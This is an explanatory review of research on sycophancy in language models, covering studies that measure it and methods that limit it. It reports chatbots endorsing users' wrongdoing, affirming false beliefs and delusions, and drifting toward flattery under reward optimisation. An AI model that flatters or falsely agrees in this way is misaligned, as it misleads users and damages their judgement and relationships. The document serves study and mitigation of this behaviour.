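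Only part of the 11-point gap is sycophancy, because the warm models' error rate was about 7 points higher even when there was no user belief to agree with. If the original model gets 20 of 100 plain questions wrong, and 35 when the user suggests a wrong answer, a warm model with the average increases would get about 27 and 46 wrong. The user's suggestion adds 15 errors for the original model and 19 for the warm model, so warmth training adds 4 errors through agreement and 7 that are unrelated to the user's opinion. The researchers' estimate that warm models are about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs probably includes both kinds of error.

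### Comparison with models trained to be cold

Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the condition, the error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the originals to 13 below. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was significant in 79% of the conditions.

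A general loss of ability and shorter replies also fail to explain the warm models' higher error rate. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would have seen little wrong. The warm models' replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 6.99 points in error rate.

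The cold models are a less exact control for GPT-4o than for the two open models. The researchers trained the warm and cold versions of the open models with identical settings, but they used a lower learning rate for the cold version of GPT-4o because its training was unstable. It may have changed less as a result.

The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the instructions that GPT-4o followed when it rewrote the replies. They call for caring language and an informal style, but also for "sincere reassurance and encouragement" and for "acknowledging and validating" the user's feelings. The models therefore learned to give emotional support as well as to use a warm tone, and they may have extended the habit of validating feelings to beliefs. A third set of models, trained on warm replies that openly correct the user, would show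 whether tone alone has the same effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the link comes from human writing, where people who want to sound kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting each other. A model that has learned this association could become more accommodating when it is trained to be warmer, even if none of the new examples contains a false statement. The effect was weaker and less consistent when the researchers only used a system prompt to tell a model to be warm. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 percentage points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B.

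This result is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that small models became more emotionally validating during imitation training but less likely to abandon correct answers. Imitation training taught the models to follow instructions and answer questions, in addition to teaching them a manner of speaking, and the gain in ability may have outweighed any harm from the manner of speaking.

### Models compared with human advisers

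Most of the Oxford questions had one right answer. Requests for personal advice usually don't, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied those. They measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, using three sets of messages:

- On 3,027 requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was about 48 points above the 39% rate of human advisers, who were newspaper columnists or Reddit users.
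- On 2,000 posts whose authors a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author 51% of the time. The human rate is zero because the researchers chose the posts that way.
- On 6,560 statements describing mostly harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the endorsement rate was 47%.

Cheng and colleagues summarise this as AI endorsing users' actions "49% more often than humans", and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) repeated the figure in the headline *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do*. Taken literally, 49% more than the human rate of 39% would be 58%. The preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues posted in 2025 under the same title as the paper, lists each model's rate on the advice requests, and the average is 87%. The difference is therefore about 48 percentage points, and the models endorsed users more than twice as often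 as people did. The Decoder correctly read the chart as showing gaps of 38 to 55 points. The 49 may be the average of the results for the three sets, which were 48, 51 and 47.

Even in percentage points, the gap depends on how the researchers counted. The rate leaves out every reply that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action, and most replies were of that kind. The preprint's counts for the advice requests also allow a calculation over all replies:

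| | Endorsed | Rejected | Neither clearly | Endorsed, among clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% | 87% |
| Human advisers | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |

The models still endorsed users about twice as often as people did, but the gap shrank to 13 points. The proportional difference was larger for open objections, which people made six times as often as the models. A chatbot can thus be sycophantic mostly by keeping quiet about a user's faults, which counting flattering phrases would not detect.

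Cheng and colleagues found almost the same endorsement rate on the advice requests for GPT-5 (90.9%) and GPT-4o (91.3%), although OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 was far less sycophantic than its predecessor. On the harmful statements, GPT-5's rate was lower, at 56.6% compared with 67.4% for GPT-4o. The comparison is imperfect because they used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, but it suggests that their test and OpenAI's measure different things.

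The Reddit posts provide the clearest evidence that models can endorse a user's behaviour without a warm tone. When the researchers made the models output only a short code for "at fault" or "not at fault", which left no room for sympathy or praise, the models still cleared the poster about half the time, compared with 56% when they could write freely. In one of the freely written replies, GPT-4o told someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable".

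### What endorsement does to the people who receive it

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. About two-thirds of them read one of four invented or adapted dilemmas, imagined themselves in it and read a reply. The other 800 recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to receive endorsement or disapproval.

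The table shows how much people's answers changed with endorsement compared with disapproval. All scales run from 1 to 7 except trust, which runs from 0 to 7.

| Outcome | Dilemmas, tone varied | Dilemmas, stated source varied | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
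| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

For the real conflicts, participants' belief that they were right rose by about 25%, and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by about 10%. These effects are smaller, as one would expect when people already have views about their own quarrel. Participants were also 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot that had endorsed them. These ratings help explain why a reward based on users' approval can favour endorsement.

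In the second experiment, some participants believed that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced their judgement just as much, so labelling replies as AI-written would probably not protect users.

The experiments had no neutral condition. For the real conflicts, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unacceptable, regardless of what had happened. Some of the gap may therefore come from the second chatbot making people doubt themselves, occasionally without good reason. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only these two extremes, and explain that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

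*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter since published in *Science*, credits the study with establishing a causal link between how developers align models and how people behave. The evidence is slightly narrower, because the experiments varied what a chatbot told people, not how a developer had trained it, and mostly measured intentions. The closest measure of behaviour was a letter that participants wrote to the other person in the dilemma. After disapproval from the chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% after endorsement.

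### Changing the tone of the same message

The first experiment also varied tone. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in the voice of a close friend while keeping its content. In one dilemma, a man had told his family about his wife's pregnancy three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. The neutral endorsement began "You're not in the wrong", and the warm one began "Hey there, you're definitely not in the wrong". The criticism also came in both styles, and the warm version began by saying it was important to be honest, "as a friend would".

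The preprint gives the effect of endorsement in the neutral style and the amount by which warmth changed that effect. Adding the two gives the last column here:

| Effect of endorsement compared with disapproval | Neutral replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +2.00 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.55 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.22 |
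| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | −0.02 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.26 |

Tone made no significant difference to the first two outcomes. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's tone is unlikely to fix the problem, because a chatbot that tells users they are right misleads them as much in a flat tone as in a friendly one.

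This result is compatible with the Oxford study because the two experiments changed different things. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warm and found that the content of the models' replies changed. Cheng and colleagues kept the content of each message fixed, changed its tone, and measured the effect on readers. Suppose that, of 100 users who are in the wrong, a chatbot endorses 40 before warmth training and 50 after. The ten additional users become more convinced that they are right because of what the chatbot tells them. Rewriting all 50 endorsements in a neutral style would not undo that, but training the chatbot differently might have prevented the ten extra endorsements.

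The lower rows of the table suggest that tone matters more for how people feel about the adviser. Participants clearly preferred the reply that endorsed them when the style was neutral, but most of that preference disappeared when the style was warm, partly because warmth made people trust the critical reply more. Only the change in trust in the adviser's integrity was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, the users who asked for a warmer GPT-5 might have accepted honest criticism from a friendly chatbot, and developers could make a chatbot candid without making it less popular.

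### Agreement and praise inside the model

Whether a developer can have warmth without false agreement also depends on how a model represents the two. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that they could change agreement and praise separately. They also compared the directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to each behaviour. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

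A language model processes text in layers. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim) and genuine agreement (repeating a true one) were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The model apparently represents agreement first and only later whether the claim is true. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout, with a cosine below 0.2.

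Such a pattern might not influence what the model writes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes work by Genadi and colleagues, who could detect sycophancy in a model's internal activity but had limited success in changing it with the direction they found. Vennemeyer and colleagues' directions did change the output. The table gives the average change in percentage points across layers when they added each direction.

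| Model | Direction added | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The separation was weakest in Llama, where adding praise changed one kind of agreement by almost 8 points but changed praise itself five times as much.

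The evidence for agreement is stronger than the evidence for praise. The researchers confirmed the agreement results on harder questions about common misconceptions and in longer conversations, but had no comparable test for naturally occurring praise. Their examples of praise were conspicuous compliments, unlike the sympathy and reassurance in the Oxford training data, so the study doesn't show that warmth in general is separate from agreement.

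Even if a model represents warmth and sycophancy separately, training for one may also change the other. Adding a direction to the model's activations can target one behaviour, but training on thousands of examples changes whatever makes those examples more probable. If warm and accommodating language often occur together in the text a model first learned from, training can strengthen both, even though a researcher could still adjust each separately afterwards.

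Measures based on tone, such as the MIT group's phrase counts, therefore can't replace measures of other behaviours. Steering Qwen3 30B towards sycophantic agreement would make it repeat many more false claims while barely changing the number of compliments it gave, and steering it towards praise would do the reverse. A test of agreement is still worth running when a model's tone stays the same, as Zhang and colleagues' models showed, and there is more reason to run one when the model becomes warmer. The Oxford results suggest that the test should include false claims from users who say they are sad, because plain questions alone would have underestimated the harm.

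## Methods that limit exploitation of the reward

Developers can limit how far training moves the policy, change the reward, change how people give the feedback used to build it, or adjust the model itself. Some of these methods require more resources than others, and some that reduce praise or strange wording may leave a chatbot just as likely to agree with a user's mistake.

### Penalties and early stopping

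A KL penalty makes every change in the policy's habits costly, whether the change is good or bad, but a change of tone costs little. Suppose that 10% of the reference model's replies are cheerful, and that training raises this share to q without changing the relative frequency of replies within the cheerful group or within the rest. The KL divergence is then

q × log(q / 0.1) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / 0.9).

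| Cheerful replies after training | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.51 |
| 90% | 1.76 |
| 100% | 2.30 |

A chatbot could be cheerful in every reply while using less than a quarter of the 10 nats of KL divergence that Ziegler and colleagues allowed their policy. So although a KL penalty keeps language realistic, it does not by itself prevent a drift in tone that still sounds realistic. A penalty strong enough to prevent the drift would also limit useful changes. If the reference model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, raising that to 90% also requires a divergence of 1.76 nats.

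The penalty may weaken as a conversation goes on. The reference model bases its probabilities on everything said so far, so several cheerful replies probably make another one more likely. If the probability of a cheerful reply has risen to 60%, the penalty for replying cheerfully every time is only 0.51 nats instead of 2.30.

Early stopping means ending training before quality falls. In the earlier example from Gao and colleagues' curve, a developer who stopped at 9 nats, well before the peak at 20, would still get about 94% of the maximum quality. A KL penalty has much the same effect, since it moved their policies along the same curve, and neither method changes which replies the reward favours.

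A developer needs a measure of quality separate from the reward to decide when to stop training. The MIT group picked versions by hand, and the chosen chatbots were still noticeably polite and cheerful. If agreeing replies score higher than corrections from the start, stopping early limits the rise in agreement but doesn't prevent it.

### Cautious ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same reply. If the developer trains them separately, they will probably agree about familiar kinds of reply and disagree about unusual ones. A cautious developer can use this disagreement as a warning, either by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty for the spread:

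cautious score = average score − w × variance of the scores,

where w sets how much disagreement counts. In this hypothetical example, five reward models score three replies to a mediocre short story, and w is 0.5.

| Reply | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank advice | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Six compliments in a row | 3.0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.6 | 0.79 |
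| One tactful but undeserved compliment | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.4 | 1.50 |

One model overrates the reply with six compliments so much that it ranks above the frank advice on the plain average. Both cautious scores correct this, but neither corrects the score of the single compliment, because all five models overrate it. Models trained on the same raters' choices can easily share such a bias.

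Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested both cautious scores and the plain average. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger reward model as the standard of quality. With best-of-n sampling, they generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which allows a divergence of up to about 8.4 nats. Neither cautious score led to over-optimisation, but the plain average did when 25% of the training labels were noisy, presumably because averaging only dilutes a large error.

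They also trained policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Cautious scoring reduced over-optimisation there, but preventing it completely also required a small KL penalty. At every penalty weight they tried, the cautious ensembles matched or beat a single reward model on their measure of final quality. The main drawback is the extra computing time, since every reply needs several scores.

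To reduce the computation that an ensemble requires, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses a single reward model with three output layers, called heads, that each give a score. The researchers compared it with an ensemble of three complete models, using proxies with 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model with 6.7 billion. They trained policies for 15 passes through the data to provoke over-optimisation, which occurred with a single ordinary reward model. The three heads did about as well as the three complete models and needed one pass of training instead of three.

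Both studies measured quality by a gold model's scores for answers to prompts. They did not test long conversations or measure agreement and praise separately. There is good evidence that ensembles reduce errors that the reward models do not share, but the gold model may itself have scored flattery too highly, as may the one in Gao and colleagues' study.

### Capping the reward

Warmth can be good up to a point, so a developer can stop rewarding it beyond that point. The developer can cap the score of each reply, or set a target for the average score and stop optimizing for a higher one once the policy reaches it. The table shows both methods applied to the earlier example of a user who has failed an exam, where "amazing" stands for the reply that tells the user they're amazing.

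| Reply | Sentiment score | Before training | No cap | Each reply capped at 0.3 | Average held at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which exam was it?" | 0 | 60% | 4% | 25% | 38% |
| "I'm sorry, that must hurt." | 0.3 | 30% | 8% | 56% | 31% |
| "Amazing" | 1 | 10% | 88% | 19% | 31% |

The columns for no cap and for capped replies use a KL penalty with β = 0.2. The last column shows the policy that reaches an average sentiment of 0.4 with the smallest KL divergence. Capping each reply works better here because the praise no longer gets a higher reward than the sympathy, so it remains a third as common, as it was before training. Holding the average at 0.4 limits the total positive wording, but praise is still an efficient way to reach that average.

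These figures come from the formula for the best policy, not from experiments. They also depend on the threshold, and no single threshold suits every occasion. A score of 0.3 may be about right for a reply about a failed exam but too reserved for one about a wedding. If the developer also caps a score for accuracy, training stops rewarding improvements in accuracy above the cap, so the cap should apply only to qualities that can be excessive.

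A cap on sentiment limits praise and cheerfulness but not false agreement, because "You're right" can score below the cap whether or not the user is right. Like any bounded reward, the cap rules out the heavy-tail problem, but a chatbot could still repeat one moderately pleasant reply in every conversation. For long conversations, a developer could instead cap the total reward for praise, so that further compliments add nothing once the total reaches the limit.

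A low weight, like the 0.1 that Meta gave to hearts in one version of its chatbot, is a weaker restraint. It slows the drift but sets no stopping point, because each additional heart still increases the reward.

### Penalising sycophancy in the reward

A developer can also subtract points for sycophancy itself. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity while the model scores a reply. They trained the probe on four sets of replies labelled as sycophantic or not. Two sets contained multiple-choice answers, and two contained open-ended ones, for which they averaged the activity over the whole reply. The probe gives sycophantic replies positive scores and other replies negative ones. The new reward is

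original reward − λ × sycophancy score.

To choose λ, the researchers generated 32 comments on each poem in a calibration set and measured the standard deviations of the reward and the sycophancy score. They set λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward, which kept the reward's influence on the total larger. If the standard deviations were 2 for the reward and 3 for the sycophancy score, λ would be 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. A sycophantic comment with a reward of 4 and a sycophancy score of 3 would then get 2.5 points, while an honest one with a reward of 3.5 and a sycophancy score of −2 would get 4.5.

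The main test used 300 poems. OpenChat-3.5, an open model, commented on each poem three times, once without knowing the user's opinion, once after the user said they really liked it, and once after the user said they really disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether each of the last two comments was more positive than the first. The researchers measured how often this was true when the user liked the poem, and subtracted how often it was true when the user disliked it. A gap of 100 points means the feedback depends completely on the user's opinion, and zero means the opinion makes no difference on average.

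Choosing the best of up to 32 comments by their score from UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, widened this gap, but the same selection with the penalty narrowed it. This result is stronger evidence for the penalty than a lower score from the probe would have been.

The gap measures how far feedback follows the user's opinion, not how much praise it contains, so a chatbot that gave every poem the highest praise would have a gap of zero. The probe also detected sycophantic answers to political questions that were not in its training data, but the researchers did not test whether selection with the penalty made a chatbot correct more false beliefs. All the comments were single replies, so the study gives no evidence about longer conversations.

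Papadatos and Freedman left the loss in performance for later research, but a simple model suggests what it depends on. It assumes that both scores follow normal distributions and that a developer picks the best of 32 replies. The table gives the expected changes, measured in standard deviations, with the penalty set as in the study.

| Correlation between reward and sycophancy score | Reward, no penalty | Sycophancy, no penalty | Reward, with penalty | Sycophancy, with penalty |
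|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.07 | 0 | +1.66 | −1.24 |
| 0.5 | +2.07 | +1.03 | +1.44 | −0.57 |
| 0.9 | +2.07 | +1.86 | +1.46 | +0.67 |

If the two scores are unrelated, the penalty reduces the gain in reward by a fifth and reduces sycophancy considerably. The penalty removes more of the gain and reduces sycophancy less when the scores are closely related. Selection still makes the replies more sycophantic if the correlation is above 0.75. Some of the lost reward may not mean worse replies, since the original reward model gave higher scores partly for sycophancy.

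Picking the best of 32 replies allows a divergence of at most about 2.5 nats. A policy trained much harder could learn to give sycophantic replies that the probe misses. The detector in Shapira and colleagues' correction carries the same risk. Papadatos and Freedman noted that other researchers have found probes to be brittle. A developer also needs access to the reward model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

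### Feedback after the consequences

Unlike the remedies so far, another approach changes users' and raters' judgments by asking for them later, when a pleasing reply may no longer look good. Real consequences can take weeks to appear, so Liang and colleagues (2025) simulated them in *RLHS*. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows evaluators a likely outcome of the chatbot's advice before they judge the advice. Training then proceeds as usual on these judgments.

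In a hypothetical example, a customer asks whether a camera is waterproof, and it isn't.

| Reply | Rating at once | Rating after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's perfect for swimming!" | 6 | 1 |
| "No, it would break in water." | 4 | 5 |

A reward based on the immediate rating favours the false reply by 2 points. If the customer instead gives the rating after a simulation in which they take the camera swimming, the reward favours the honest reply by 4. This weakens the incentive to please at once, because a pleasant first reaction earns no reward if the outcome is bad. Williams and colleagues' simulated theatre-goers could not change their ratings when their tickets turned out not to exist.

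The simulation can help even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose it shows the broken camera in a fraction s of cases and otherwise leaves the ratings unchanged. The false reply's average lead is 2 − 6s, so the honest reply gets the higher average rating if s is more than one-third. But a simulator that consistently predicts good results from pleasing advice would not fix the problem, and might make evaluators more confident in their mistake.

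Liang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which a chatbot acted as a consultant, and in experiments with people. Utility, meaning how well the outcome served the user, was significantly higher than with training on immediate feedback, and users' satisfaction stayed high. They also found some evidence that training on one task improved alignment on others.

Measuring utility and satisfaction doesn't show separately how agreement and praise changed. The method should work best against false claims and bad advice that have visible consequences. It can penalise undeserved praise if, for example, a publisher later rejects a poor story that the chatbot praised. It does little to correct a chatbot that is merely too cheerful, because the cheerfulness may cause no visible harm.

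Long conversations are harder to simulate. Liang and colleagues warned that a simple prompt asking for a likely outcome may miss the causes and effects in a process with many stages. A user's growing dependence on a chatbot is one such process, since it can develop without any single reply causing it. The researchers suggested simulations that adapt to the situation and to what the user does over time.

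### Persona vectors and other changes to the model

Training on better examples is the simplest way to change a model directly. Papadatos and Freedman describe how Wei and colleagues trained four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM on survey questions about language technology, paired with correct answers that did not depend on the user's opinion. This reduced sycophancy on similar questions by 20% on average. It did not help with questions about philosophy or politics, so the models had apparently learned to handle one kind of question rather than to answer independently in general.

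Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, let developers act on a trait through the model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that a program can extract a vector from a written description of the trait. The vector is the difference between the model's average activity in replies that show the trait and in replies that don't.

Developers can first use the sycophancy direction for monitoring. Suppose a chatbot's activity averages 2 along this direction, and a new version's averages 3.5 on the same messages. The developer would have reason to examine the new version's replies, even if they contained no more compliments than the old version's. Developers can also use the measurement to flag training examples that lie far along the direction, so people can inspect or remove them before the model trains on them.

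A developer can also steer the model with the vector while it writes a reply, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did with their directions. The textbook suggests that suppressing a trait this way could undo unwanted changes from earlier training. Steering doesn't require retraining, but it has to be applied during every reply.

A developer can also add the vector during training and remove it afterwards. Suppose the training examples would normally move a model from 2 to 5 along the sycophancy direction. If the developer adds 3 during training, the model's activity already matches the examples on this trait, so training should change the weights less in that direction. Once the vector is removed, the model should end up near 2, though real training will rarely be this tidy. Unlike filtering the data, this method lets the model learn other things from the same examples.

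In an earlier steering experiment by Rimsky and colleagues, which Papadatos and Freedman also describe, subtracting a sycophancy vector made two Llama 2 models less sycophantic, but so did adding it. The method also generalized poorly to open-ended questions. Developers should therefore test both adding and subtracting the vector, because a fall in sycophancy after subtraction might come from disturbing the model in general.

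A persona vector may reduce agreement or only praise, depending on the replies used to extract it. If the sycophantic examples both flatter users and endorse their mistakes, the vector mixes the two behaviors. *« Tu as raison »* ("You're right"), an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports a study from the October 2026 EMNLP conference that separated them. The description matches *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, whose results suggest that separate vectors are better than a single sycophancy vector.

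They could also help to preserve warmth. The textbook describes work that added and subtracted ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions. Suppose that unit-length vectors for warmth and false agreement have a cosine of 0.4. Subtracting 5 units of false agreement would also reduce warmth by 2. Subtracting about 6 units and adding 2.4 units of warmth would reduce false agreement by the same amount, with no change along the warmth direction. This calculation covers only the geometry, so the resulting replies would still need testing.

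### Corrections during a conversation

Rewording users' messages before the model answers them may reduce sycophancy without further training. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models were more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions. Models also appeared to agree more when the user seemed more committed to a position. Rewriting a message as a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. For example, "My business plan can't fail" would become "Could my business plan fail?" A developer can use the system prompt to tell the model to do this. However, the rewritten question may lose signs of the user's mood, so a chatbot that needs to respond kindly should also see the original message.

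Such an instruction has to keep working as the conversation gets longer. Coirault (2026) describes a longer test, Psychosis-Bench, in *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?*, a Clubic article about a Georgia Tech study on curbing sycophancy. In each of the test's 16 scenarios, a simulated user shows signs of delusional thinking over 12 exchanges. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), which introduced the test, found that all the models it examined tended to reinforce delusions and enable harm, and intervened too little to keep users safe.

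The paper describes sycophancy as a core cause, but comparing models on its scenarios can't establish that. The researchers based the scenarios on existing reports, which may not cover every kind of delusion. They thought it highly probable that longer, more realistic conversations would be worse, but 12 exchanges can't confirm this.

Small experiments in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) suggest that a brief correction may not last. Luthra used simulated users who made delusional claims to versions of Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Qwen, and tried three interventions: telling the model at the fourth turn to be honest, telling it that its engagement had made the user more confident, and asking it to assess its own behaviour. After each intervention, the models explicitly disagreed with the user. But when the user returned to the original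 claim, the models went back to affirming it within a few turns.

The models criticised the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them outside the conversation, so they had the necessary knowledge. Luthra's preferred explanation is that the model's own earlier approval makes further approval more likely and outweighs a short correction, but this is still untested. Most of the interventions involved only one model, so the results may not hold for others. If they do, a developer could regularly send the user's main claim to a copy of the model that has not seen the conversation, and give its assessment to the chatbot before the chatbot replies.
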